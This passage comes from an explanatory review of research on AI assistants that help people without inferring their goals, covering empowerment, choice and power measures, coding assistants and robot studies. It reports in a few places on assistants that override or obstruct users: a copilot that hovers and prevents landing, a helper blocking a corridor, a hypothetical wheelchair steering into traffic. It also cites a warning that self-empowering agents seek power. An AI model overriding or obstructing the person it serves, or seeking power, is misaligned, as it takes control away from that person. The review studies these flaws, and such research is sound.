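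Du and colleagues compared two copilots. Both earned reward for landing at the flags, so both could benefit from inferring the landing site from the player's inputs. Only one also received the bonus for keeping the craft controllable. At each state, the computer simulated ten random flights and used the variance of the craft's final positions as the bonus. The comparison therefore tested what the bonus added, not whether goal-agnostic help works better than goal inference.

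The researchers first tested the copilots with simulated players. A fully trained player that could see the flags landed successfully 58.2 percent of the time without a copilot. The researchers then made four handicapped versions of this player. One did nothing, one repeated its previous action with probability 0.85, one chose a wrong action with probability 0.3, and one steered left and right without using the main engine. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot for each player, averaged over ten training runs.

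| Simulated player | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Often chooses wrongly | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the player that often chose wrongly. That player did worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. The bonus made no real difference for the player that repeated its actions.

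Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played the game. They practised for 25 flights and flew 50 with each copilot, without being told how the copilots differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first to separate the copilot's contribution from the player's own improvement. Each copilot had already trained on 500 flights with the simulated player that repeated its actions, and continued to train with the participant.

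On average, people landed 17 percent of flights with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the one that received the bonus. The standard deviations were 9 and 7 percentage points, and a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001). Most flights with the better copilot still failed. The study didn't report how often participants landed without a copilot, so we can't tell how much either copilot helped.

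Participants said the better copilot steadied and slowed the craft but left them with somewhat less control of the side thrusters. The copilot learned to steady the craft because of the bonus, without being explicitly programmed to do so, and most players learned to work with it.

The survey gives weaker evidence that people felt more in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control of the craft at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. They rated their agreement that the copilot made parts of the task easier at 6.4 with the bonus and 5.55 without it. Only the difference in ease remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The average preference for the copilot with the bonus was 4.9. Answers varied widely, but the most common was 7, a strong preference.

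The weight c had to be small. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated players and found that 0.001 worked best. With too much weight on the bonus, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go in many directions and a landed one can't. The reward for landing limited this, but a copilot trained on the bonus alone would have been rewarded for preventing the landing that the player wanted.

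### What the stand-in leaves out

Variance, the stand-in for empowerment, can be high even when a person has no control. The woman who enters a random room whichever door she heads for has zero empowerment, but her simulated futures would end in all four rooms. Their variance would be the same as if she chose among the doors at random in good light. To treat variance as a sign of control, Du and colleagues have to assume that chance disturbances are small and about the same size in every state.

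Another reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper illustrated this with an assistive wheelchair that has to cross a road. Almost every attempt at a pedestrian crossing ends on the other side, while attempts in the middle of traffic can end in many different ways. A wheelchair that maximised the variety of outcomes could therefore take its occupant into the traffic.

Unlike empowerment, variance also depends on distance. Four rooms spaced two metres apart in a line give someone 2 bits of empowerment, while two rooms twenty metres apart give only 1. But if the person is equally likely to end up in each room, the variance of their position is 5 square metres with the four rooms and 100 with the two. A robot using variance as a stand-in for empowerment would choose the two distant rooms.

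The random actions cause a further problem, because people don't move at random. Suppose the kitchen is ten steps from the armchair in a straight line. Someone who chose each step at random from four directions would walk straight there about once in a million attempts. Ten simulations would almost certainly miss the kitchen, so they would measure how far the woman might shuffle around her chair. The stand-in could still be higher when the floor is clear, but a box outside the kitchen door might not affect it.

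Exact empowerment makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the front door has a four-digit code. One of the 10,000 possible sequences opens it, so the woman's key presses can produce two results, and the keypad gives her 1 bit of empowerment whether or not she remembers the code. Random simulations would hardly ever open the door, so the stand-in would give her almost no credit even if she knew the code. Heitzig and Potham criticize empowerment more generally for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they reach their goals.

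The conference accepted Du and colleagues' paper, although the summary of its reviews noted the simple test worlds and the assumptions about noise. The paper is best read now as an early demonstration. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested the method in 2024. On grids with more blocks, the method did worse than a robot acting at random, and in a cooking game it did no better than a random robot.

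Even an exact calculation of empowerment can count control that nobody has a use for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two robots that spend three steps assisting a person with four possible goals. One robot lets the person reach any of the goals. The other blocks all four but gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the helpful robot, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore offer the switches. Effective empowerment is calculated from how the person actually behaves instead of from the maximum, so the switches would add nothing to it if the person never touched them.

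## Do these methods work outside small simulated worlds?

*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between a person's actions and what follows, calculated from how the person and the assistant actually behave. In the hall with boxes in front of the bedroom and the living room, the woman has 1.58 bits of ordinary empowerment whatever her habits are. Her effective empowerment is 1.5 bits if she picks one of the four doors at random, and 0 if she always heads for the kitchen, because then neither her choice nor its result ever varies.

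A person with a settled purpose therefore scores low. The score also stays at 0 if a robot pushes a box in front of the kitchen door, because she then ends up in the hall every time, which is just as predictable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that if we know someone's goal and they pursue it without randomness, their actions generate no information of this kind.

An assistant that doesn't know a person's goal sees more variety in where she goes than one that does. Suppose she wants tea from the kitchen on half her trips and medicine from the bathroom on the other half, and always walks straight to the right room. Each trip then carries 1 bit of information, all of it about which of the two she wanted. A box in front of the kitchen door doesn't reduce this, because she now ends up in the hall on tea trips and in the bathroom on medicine trips, which are just as easy to tell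 apart.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a similar case with two goals. One version of a system gives people the outcome they are pursuing 90 percent of the time, and what happens carries 0.9 bits of information about their goal. The other version swaps the outcomes, so people who want the first thing get the second. What happens still carries 0.9 bits, although nobody ever gets what they want.

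Researchers use effective empowerment because they can estimate it from what people do, without working out the best way people could act. In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), Ji, Levine and colleagues use a hiker on a mountain to illustrate how it differs from ordinary empowerment. A hiker who maximises ordinary empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, while one who maximises effective empowerment takes different trails down on different occasions.

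### Learning the score from experience

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to increase

E = E[ Σ γᵗ I(hₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ], summed over all moments t from 0 onwards.

Here hₜ is what the person does at moment t, sₜ is the situation at that moment, s⁺ is the situation at a randomly chosen later moment, and γ is the discount factor. Because the formula adds up the person's influence over time, the assistant can gain from an action now that gives the person more influence later.

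The difficulty is estimating the mutual information without a simulator. Myers and colleagues use three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a *representation*:

- φ(s, r, h) represents the current situation together with the robot's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, r) represents the same thing without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later situation.

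The computer compares the present situation with a possible future by multiplying their lists of numbers, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A high total should mean that this future is likely to follow.

The networks learn this through a matching exercise. Two records from the flat might show that the woman turned left and was in the kitchen a little later, and that another time she turned right and was in the bathroom. The computer has to match each present with its own future. If the left turn scores 2 with the kitchen and 0 with the bathroom, the computer gives the correct match a probability of e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the networks to increase the probability of correct matches over large batches of records, both from presents to futures and from futures to presents. Researchers call this training objective a *contrastive loss* because the networks learn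 from the contrast between right and wrong matches.

The assistant's reward is the difference between the scores with and without the person's action:

reward = (φ(s, r, h) − φ′(s, r)) · ψ(s⁺).

Well-trained networks make this reward equal to the logarithm of how many times more likely the future became once the person acted, plus a constant that doesn't affect the assistant's choices. With two doors blocked and the woman choosing at random, she has a 1 in 4 chance of ending up in the kitchen. Walking towards it makes this certain, so the reward is log₂(4), or 2 bits. The reward for walking towards the bathroom is also 2 bits. Walking towards a blocked door makes it certain that she stays in the hall, which already had a 1 in 2 chance, so the reward is 1 bit. The average is 1.5 bits, which is her effective empowerment.

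In each round of training, the person and the assistant act together, the computer stores what happened, the networks train on matching with those records, and the assistant adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward. An assistant that always took whichever action was most empowering at that moment did far worse than one that also planned for later moments. Leaving the assistant's own action out of the networks' input also made learning harder, especially in more crowded worlds.

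The assistant learns by trial and error, so someone has to put up with it while it is still bad at helping. This doesn't matter when the person is simulated, but the woman in the flat would have to live with a robot that hadn't yet learned to put boxes against the wall.

### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a long enough time horizon,

√E ≤ (β / e) × J.

J is the average reward the person collects, on a scale from 0 to 1, across everything the person might want. The number e is about 2.718, and β is the reliability number from the Boltzmann model. Rearranging the inequality shows that J is at least (e / β) × √E. If β is 10 and E is 1, the person's average reward is at least 0.27, and if E rises to 4, it is at least 0.54. Increasing effective empowerment therefore raises the minimum possible average reward, although the actual average could stay the same.

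The proof starts from the idea that, over a long horizon, we can learn about the distant future from a person's action only by learning what the person wants. A noisily rational person's actions reveal what they want only when some actions bring more reward than others, because otherwise the person chooses at random. High effective empowerment therefore requires that the person's actions bring them some reward.

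The theorem unrealistically assumes that all wants are equally likely, and it also requires that the person can eventually reach every state. Myers and colleagues say the argument also works for other distributions of wants, but only with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. A designer who knew that correction would already know a good deal about people's goals.

Ji and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the 2024 method, show that the benefit of empowerment depends heavily on all wants being equally likely. They study an agent that increases its own empowerment and then receives a task. When the world has a finite number of states and the task favours none of them in advance, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum reward. But when tasks favour some states, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to do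 the task.

For the woman, this would be like a robot that could clear either the bathroom door or a passage with eight empty cupboards. If she were equally likely to want to be in each of these nine places, clearing the passage would be the better choice.

Ji and colleagues also find that empowerment can rank two situations wrongly even when no state is special. Two destinations that someone can reach reliably may give them more empowerment than three they reach less reliably, even though the three offer a higher average reward. When positions vary continuously, a very large number of distinguishable futures can also be almost identical. For example, a robot could give someone a choice of a thousand positions for a chair, each a millimetre from the next.

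Effective empowerment partly avoids the cupboard problem, because cupboards the woman never enters add nothing to her score. But it also gives no credit for places she has given up on. If the front door has been stuck for a year and she no longer tries it, freeing it adds nothing until she starts trying it again.

Myers and colleagues raise another objection themselves. Having a child leaves a family with fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for this reason. Many of the things people want most, such as a marriage or a dog, close off other possibilities.

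### Blocks and a simulated kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested the method in the grid world that Du and colleagues had used, adding blocks to make it harder. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the older one but eventually did about as well. With five, seven and ten blocks, it did much better than the older method and two methods that inferred what the person wanted.

They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded human play took the human's role. It picked up ingredients and cooked them while the assistant carried ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

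| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | Older empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The last column is the most informative. In the Cramped Room, an assistant that acted at random did far better than one that tried to infer the reward, probably because the simulated cook could manage reasonably well alone and a mistaken helper gets in the way in a small kitchen. The new method increased the reward by 21 to 40 percent compared with random actions, which is a real improvement but much smaller than its gain over the older method, which scored 5.1.

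The result is also weak evidence of how well the best goal inference works. The reward-inference method in the table had to infer a reward function from behaviour in the game. Nobody tested the assistant from *AssistanceZero*, which appeared a year later, in these kitchens.

In the Coordination Ring, the assistant learned a behavior that looks polite. It waited for the human cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one too, although another pot was nearly full. Filling that other pot first might have produced a meal sooner, but the assistant's reward depended on the effect of the human's actions, so it followed the human's lead.

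No real person took part in any of these experiments, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently from the simulated ones. Even the simulated cook that imitated people could not show whether a real person would find the assistant a nuisance.

### Writing the predictable part and then stopping

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to coding, which people already do with AI assistants. Their method, Empower, trains a coding assistant to write the predictable part of a program and then stop. An ordinary assistant may suggest a long block of code that starts well but then implements the wrong thing, and the programmer has to find and fix the mistake.

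The method takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point, and asks how much of the remaining text the assistant should learn to write. A language model reads the text before the cut and gives a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, in what actually follows. The training example is the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η,

where η is a threshold that the designers choose. This is the same as requiring the continuation's probability to be above 2 to the power −η.

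Say a programmer has typed the beginning of a loop, and the next seven tokens have these probabilities:

| Token | Its probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| the loop's upper limit | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| a closing bracket | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| a colon | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| the first word inside the loop | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| the next word | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| the next word | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| the next word | 0.6 | 0.04 |

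In the simulated experiments η was 0.32, so the continuation needed a probability above 0.80. The assistant would learn to stop after the colon and let the programmer decide what the loop does. In the study with real people η was 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above 0.0625. That assistant would also learn to write three words of the loop's contents, which is much less cautious than "complete the obvious" suggests.

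Predictability is only loosely connected with empowerment. The effective empowerment of the programmer's next token can't be greater than the uncertainty about what that token will be, so predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the program, and the assistant may as well write it. But unpredictable text can also be unimportant. Programmers differ over whether to call a variable "total" or "result", for example, and the program works the same either way. An important choice can also be predictable, if most people would write one thing and this programmer needs another.

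The method is meant to learn from text that people wrote, but in the experiments it learned from programs that Gemma, a language model, wrote. These programs were attempts at 4,138 competitive programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues kept them whether or not they worked.

### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues then had language models play the programmer on 554 problems. The programmer read the problem, then worked through up to 50 rounds, accepting or rejecting a suggestion and adding up to ten tokens in each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, followed by the percentage of suggestions accepted, for one assistant model, Llama-3.1-8B, with each of two larger models as the programmer.

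| Assistant | Gemma as programmer | Larger Llama as programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with Empower | 17.6, 67.0 | 28.2, 31.7 |
| Untrained | 6.4, 38.3 | 17.0, 29.7 |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4, 64.9 | 15.6, 53.7 |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0, 23.1 | 9.7, 16.5 |

Both programmers solved more problems with Empower, which also did best with two other assistant models. How often the programmer accepts suggestions (last column) is a poor measure of help. The programmer accepted more than half of the untrained assistant's short suggestions but solved fewer problems with them. So the researchers also used a score that rewards correct programs and subtracts points for every token the programmer reads or writes. For example, a correct program scores about 0.82 if the programmer read 1,000 suggested tokens and wrote 200. Empower also had the best score on this measure.

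The 2025 abstract reports a 192 percent increase in success over an assistant trained by imitation, which roughly matches the rise from 9.7 to 28.2 in the last column. The imitator was the weakest alternative in that column, and the increase over the untrained assistant was 66 percent. The abstract of the version that Ellis and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, omits the 192 percent figure. The comparisons also don't include a programmer working alone, so it is unclear how much any of the assistants helped.

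### Eighteen real programmers

The study with people had 18 participants. Each wrote Python code to simulate either a player walking across a grid with squares of lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which during the sessions.

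| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventy-eight percent of the participants preferred Empower, and its suggestions had a 31 percent higher acceptance rate. Ellis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.015 for the preference, which matches a one-sided test, where only results in Empower's favour count as evidence. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. The differences in acceptance and deletion were clearer than the difference in relevance, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

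These numbers are good evidence that people found Empower less annoying. Participants rejected more than nine out of ten suggestions from either assistant, and Empower made fewer and shorter ones. Multiplying the averages suggests that the average participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower probably did less of the work.

It is less clear whether Empower gave participants more control. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants got further with the problem or finished it sooner, and the questionnaire had no question about how much in control they felt. The other assistant differed from Empower in both its training and the length of its suggestions, and the human study didn't include an assistant that simply made short suggestions. Participants may have preferred Empower partly because its suggestions were shorter.

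People's preferences can also be a misleading sign of whether an assistant empowers them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Fourteen votes out of eighteen for an assistant that holds back are encouraging, since people could have preferred the one that did more, but the votes don't measure empowerment.

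### Is prediction already goal inference?

Empower's instructions to the assistant include the request to "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be". That sounds like an admission, and there is a mathematical reason to take it seriously. If g stands for the programmer's goal, then

P(next | text) = Σ P(g | text) × P(next | text, g),

where the sum runs over all the goals the programmer might have. A model that predicts the next token well behaves as though it had estimated each goal's probability and averaged over them.

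A programmer might be writing code to find either the largest or the smallest number in a list. Both goals need the same loop through the list, so the loop is predictable. The comparison that follows needs a "greater than" sign for one goal and a "less than" sign for the other. If the goals are equally likely, each sign has a probability of one half, and with the strict threshold the assistant learns to stop there. But if the programmer has named the function "find_max", the "greater than" sign may have a probability of 0.95, and the assistant writes it. It has then used evidence about the goal to decide what to do, as a goal-inferring assistant would. With the looser threshold in the human study, the assistant would not stop even at a probability of one half.

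Ellis and colleagues could fairly reply that the training objective contains no reward function and no score for finishing the program. The model that estimates the probabilities receives only the code so far, not the problem the programmer is working on. So Empower predicts what someone will do without estimating what would be good for them. This matters when people make mistakes. If programmers often start counting from the wrong number at some point in a program, the predictable continuation contains the error, and the assistant learns to write it. An assistant that had inferred the goal could correct the error.

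In return, Empower avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it never has to separate what people want from their mistakes. This is probably a good trade in coding, since programmers can run their code and find the error. It is a worse trade for the woman who has left her tablets on the shelf five evenings in a row, because an assistant that only predicted her behaviour would expect her to leave them there on the sixth.

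The method of Myers and colleagues also involves prediction. Its networks learn which situations tend to follow from each of the woman's actions, and this depends on where she usually goes. Both methods still count as goal-agnostic, but they use information closely related to an estimate of the person's goal and would work less well without that information.

### When the assistant does most of the work

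Empower was a test of code completion, in which an assistant finishes a line and waits, but much of programming no longer works this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The company's engineers now give Claude a goal and don't need to specify the method.

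Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Claude classified the decisions, so the percentages are rough.

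An assistant probably shouldn't stop wherever its user becomes unpredictable, because many decisions about how to do something are unpredictable and users seem happy to leave them to Claude. An agent following Empower's rule might stop to let the user choose a file name. Agents would instead have to identify the decisions the user cares about making, which is harder without some idea of what the user wants.

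Delegating more doesn't necessarily mean controlling less. In Anthropic's data, a typical instruction led to about five actions when it came from a novice and about twelve when it came from an expert. The experts' sessions also succeeded more often. This is only a correlation, but it fits common experience: people who know what they want can hand over a bigger job. Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming problems and left more general coding to future work.

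### Newer systems and tests with people

Recent work on scaling up empowerment has mostly concerned an agent's control over its own future. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains a policy to seek states from which the agent itself can strongly influence what happens many steps later. Better methods of estimating empowerment might eventually help assistants too, but it is crucial whose empowerment they are trained to increase. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would produce an agent that seeks power in general.

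Researchers building systems that infer people's goals have run more tests with people. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that shares control with its user while inferring the user's goal. Eleven of 12 participants preferred it to the alternatives, which included controlling the robot on their own. Participants complained that one rival system often resisted their inputs and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. In *Assistron* (2026), 17 novices used speech and a joystick to get a robot to rearrange objects. The robot had to infer what they intended, and they spent half as much time actively controlling it as they did with the joystick alone.

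*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* also tested asking with real users. Its 76 participants worked with an assistant trained to ask about their intentions. They answered 2.8 questions on average, compared with 4.9 for the untrained version, and got results closer to what they wanted, but they read and wrote more text with each answer.

A goal-agnostic assistant might avoid the wrong guesses and resisted inputs that people complained about. But researchers have mostly tested goal-inferring and goal-agnostic assistants on different tasks with different people, so the results are hard to compare. The participants were also unlike the people who most need care. The novices who tried Assistron were aged 18 to 40, and the programmers who tried Empower could reject a bad suggestion by pressing a key.

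## Which other objectives avoid guessing the goal?

Measuring someone's empowerment requires knowing their actions, but Franzmeyer and colleagues measure only where the person might end up, which they call the person's *choice*. They define it in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the person might be in after a set number of steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the uncertainty about that later state, in bits.
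- *Immediate choice* is the uncertainty about the person's next action. It equals entropic choice one step ahead if every action leads somewhere different.

In the hall with two blocked doors, the woman can end up in the kitchen, the bathroom or the hall, so her discrete choice is 3. If she picks one of the four doors at random, her entropic choice is 1.5 bits. Her immediate choice is 2 bits, because attempts on the two blocked doors count as different actions even though both leave her in the hall.

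### Learning choice by watching

A robot can learn to estimate discrete and entropic choice by watching how often each state follows each other state. It uses these frequencies to work out where the woman might be several steps later. It assumes that it will stay still in the meantime, because its own position is part of the state and it could otherwise raise the score by moving around.

Like variance, entropic choice does not account for the woman's actions, so it does not distinguish results she chooses from results that happen by chance. If she ends up in a random room in the dark, her entropic choice is still 2 bits. It can equal her empowerment only when each action has one certain result.

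Franzmeyer and colleagues hope that choice helps people, based on a 2019 proof by Turner and colleagues. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a matching set plus some extra futures. Under certain conditions, the second action is best for more of the goals an agent might have. This makes it a good bet when the goal is unknown, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular person will benefit.

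The tests used only simulated agents. In one grid world, an agent wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the assistant only had to stay out of the way. The assistant did well in both worlds when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later moments.

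With a short look-ahead and the same weight on later moments, the assistant stood in the entrance to the corridor and kept the other agent out. An agent in a corridor has few places to step next, so blocking the entrance preserved the agent's choices but kept it away from what it wanted. A home robot with this fault might keep the woman out of a narrow larder. Du and colleagues' method had a similar problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried it with every look-ahead from one step to twelve, and only a two-step look-ahead worked in both worlds.

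In a larger test, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. An assistant rewarded only for how much immediate choice its partner had helped about as well as one that shared the partner's reward. This makes sense because an agent waiting beside an apple has only one sensible action, staying put, and the assistant can free it to move by coming to help.

In a game of tag, three assistants trained with the choice reward learned to get between another agent and its pursuers. The pursuers caught the agent less often than when the assistants were trained with the agent's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the choice reward changes at every step, while the agent's reward gives the assistants little information until a pursuer catches the agent.

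In both of these tests, the researchers calculated choice directly from the other agent's policy, so the results don't show that an assistant could have learned it by watching. In a simpler test, the assistant did have to learn it that way. Each round, it received one unit of each of three resources, which it could give to either of two consumers or discard. Each consumer wanted only two of the three. Consumers failed to find the resource they tried to use about 8 percent of the time with this assistant, the same as with one trained on their preferences, and 34 percent of the time with random distribution.

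Of the three measures, immediate choice is probably the least suitable for people. It is high when someone's next action is hard to predict, but the woman may be unpredictable either because she has several good options or because she is confused. If the robot took the labels off her tablet boxes, she would pick among them more randomly and her score would rise.

### How many goals could she attain?

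Heitzig and Potham measure what someone could do on purpose. For each possible goal g, their robot estimates V(g), the probability that the person would attain g if she wanted it. In their 2025 paper, the person's power is

power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The number ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliable results, and Heitzig and Potham choose 2.

Suppose the woman has only two possible goals, to be in the kitchen or to be in the bathroom, and she always ends up in one of those rooms.

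| Situation | V(kitchen) | V(bathroom) | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can get to either room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She always ends up in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| She ends up in a random room | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| She can rely on the kitchen only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| She usually gets to either room | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The random room now scores badly, which corrects the main fault of entropic choice. But in the last two rows, the measure assigns more power to a woman who always gets to the kitchen and half the time to the bathroom than to one who usually gets to both. Heitzig and Potham intend this, because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty. The ranking is less attractive if the woman keeps her medicine in the bathroom, because she would reach it only half the time.

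The result also depends on how the designers divide up the goals. If they list the kettle, the fridge and the sink separately, opening the kitchen door can add three times as much to the sum as opening the bathroom door. So even though the robot doesn't guess which goal the woman has, the designers' list affects how much each part of her life counts.

Because V(g) depends on what the person knows and how well she chooses, a robot that maximises her power behaves differently from one that maximises ordinary empowerment. Suppose she chooses from a menu of k options, each of which achieves a different goal, and she follows the Boltzmann model with a reliability β of 2. With two options, she picks the right one 88 percent of the time and has 0.63 bits of power. With six, she is right only 60 percent of the time, but her power rises to 1.09 bits. With twenty, she is right only 28 percent of the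 time, and her power falls to 0.65 bits. The robot should therefore offer about six options, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

The robot also has a reason to double-check. Heitzig and Potham (2026) give the example of a person who gives or confirms the wrong command 10 percent of the time. If the robot obeys at once, she gets what she wanted with probability 0.9. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when her two answers differ, the probability rises to about 0.99. With a small discount for delay, the two plans are worth 0.89 and 0.96, so asking once is still better than obeying at once. Asking twice is worth slightly less than asking once because of the extra delay.

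In the 2025 model, the person assumes the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. If the robot has a row of unlabelled buttons, she has no reason to think pressing one will help her. The robot can increase her power by labelling the buttons and committing to do what each label describes. It doesn't need to know which button she will want.

### Combining several people's power

A robot in a household needs some way to weigh one person's power against another's. Let X be the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of goals a person can reliably attain. Heitzig and Potham reward the robot for keeping

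Σ 1/X^ξ

low, where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets how much the robot favours those with the least power. They choose ξ = 1. A further adjustment discourages the robot from trading a lot of power now for a lot later.

Suppose the woman can attain 2 goals and her visiting grandson can attain 8. The total is 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.625. Doubling the grandson's goals would reduce it to 0.563, while doubling the woman's would reduce it to 0.375, so the robot should help her first.

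Heitzig and Potham want the robot never to take away a person's last choice between two goals for someone else's benefit. Their objective ensures this when there are two people, such as a woman and her grandson. Each person adds 1 divided by the number of goals they can attain, and the robot tries to keep the total low. If each can attain 2 goals, the total is 1. If the robot leaves the woman with only one goal, she alone adds 1, so the total stays above 1 however many goals her grandson gains.

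This fails with three people. If each can attain 2 goals, the total is 1.5. Leaving the woman with one goal and giving each of the others 8 lowers the total to 1.25, so the robot would do it. According to the 2026 paper, when everyone starts with a choice between two goals, the robot won't take away one person's last choice, however much up to 2^ξ − 1 others would gain. Protecting every resident of a 30-person care home would therefore require a ξ of about 5. With ξ that high, the robot would give almost all its attention to whoever had the least power, even if it could do very little for them.

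Heitzig and Potham's simulation contained only one person, so it didn't test any of this. A locked door separated a simulated human from part of a small grid. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and didn't know which one the human wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the doorway. This takes more steps than pushing a block aside, and the robot learned it without a reward for any single step. But its model had to cover only one human and a handful of squares. The 2026 paper adds proofs about simple situations and leaves larger tests to a planned companion paper.

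In the later paper, Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise with goal inference. A robot could start by treating all goals alike, then gradually give more weight to those the person seems to have. Depending on how fast it learned and forgot, it would behave more like an assistant that infers goals or more like one that only keeps options open.

### Penalties for closing off options

Some objectives only discourage a robot from reducing what is possible. Two examples add a penalty to whatever reward the robot already has for its task. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The original experiments used small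 simulated worlds.

Suppose the robot is carrying laundry and could save time by pushing a heavy box out of its way, but doing so would permanently jam the bathroom door. The shortcut is worth 0.2, and the penalty for making one of the four rooms unreachable is 0.5. The robot should therefore take the longer route, even though nobody told it that access to the bathroom matters.

But if the box was already against the door when the robot arrived, leaving it there carries no penalty. These methods compare the robot's effect with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing, and doing nothing leaves the door jammed. A robot with no task and only the penalty would do best to stand still. Attainable utility preservation may even discourage the robot from moving the box, because its original form penalises increases in ability as well as losses.

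Heitzig and Potham point out that both methods measure the robot's options instead of the human's. A robot that can open the front door by radio loses no options when it locks the door, even if the woman can't find her key. Designers could instead apply the restraint to her power, and Heitzig and Potham mention a possible requirement that human power never fall below its starting level. They warn that this might be impossible for a robot, and it probably would be if the robot were caring for an old woman who is slowly losing her strength.

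### Interfaces that learn what a signal means

A person may have no reliable way to act. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) studies people who have to act through an interface, such as one that lets them control a robot arm with eye movements. The interface has to turn their signals into actions without being given their goals or the correct action for each signal.

Their method scores an interface by the mutual information between the user's signal C and the change it produces, from situation S to situation S′:

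score = I(C; S, S′) = H(C) − H(C | S, S′).

Suppose a woman steers a wheelchair by tilting her head left or right, equally often. If the chair always turns the way she tilts, anyone who sees it turn can tell which way she tilted her head, so the score is 1 bit. If the chair turns right whatever she does, the score is 0.

The score is also supposed to favour interfaces that people find intuitive. Reddy and colleagues compare an ordinary keyboard with one whose keys are scrambled. Both give the typist the same power to produce letters, but people press keys more erratically on the scrambled one. The researchers therefore add two quantities, one for the user's influence on the situation and one for how closely the user's signals fit the situation:

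[H(C | S) − H(C | S, S′)] + [H(C) − H(C | S)].

The term H(C | S), which represents erratic signals, appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Influence alone would reward erratic typing, but the combined score neither rewards nor directly penalises it. If every key types a different letter, the score is H(C), the variety of keys the person presses, however the keys are arranged. This weakens the argument that the score favours intuitive interfaces, so the experiments matter more.

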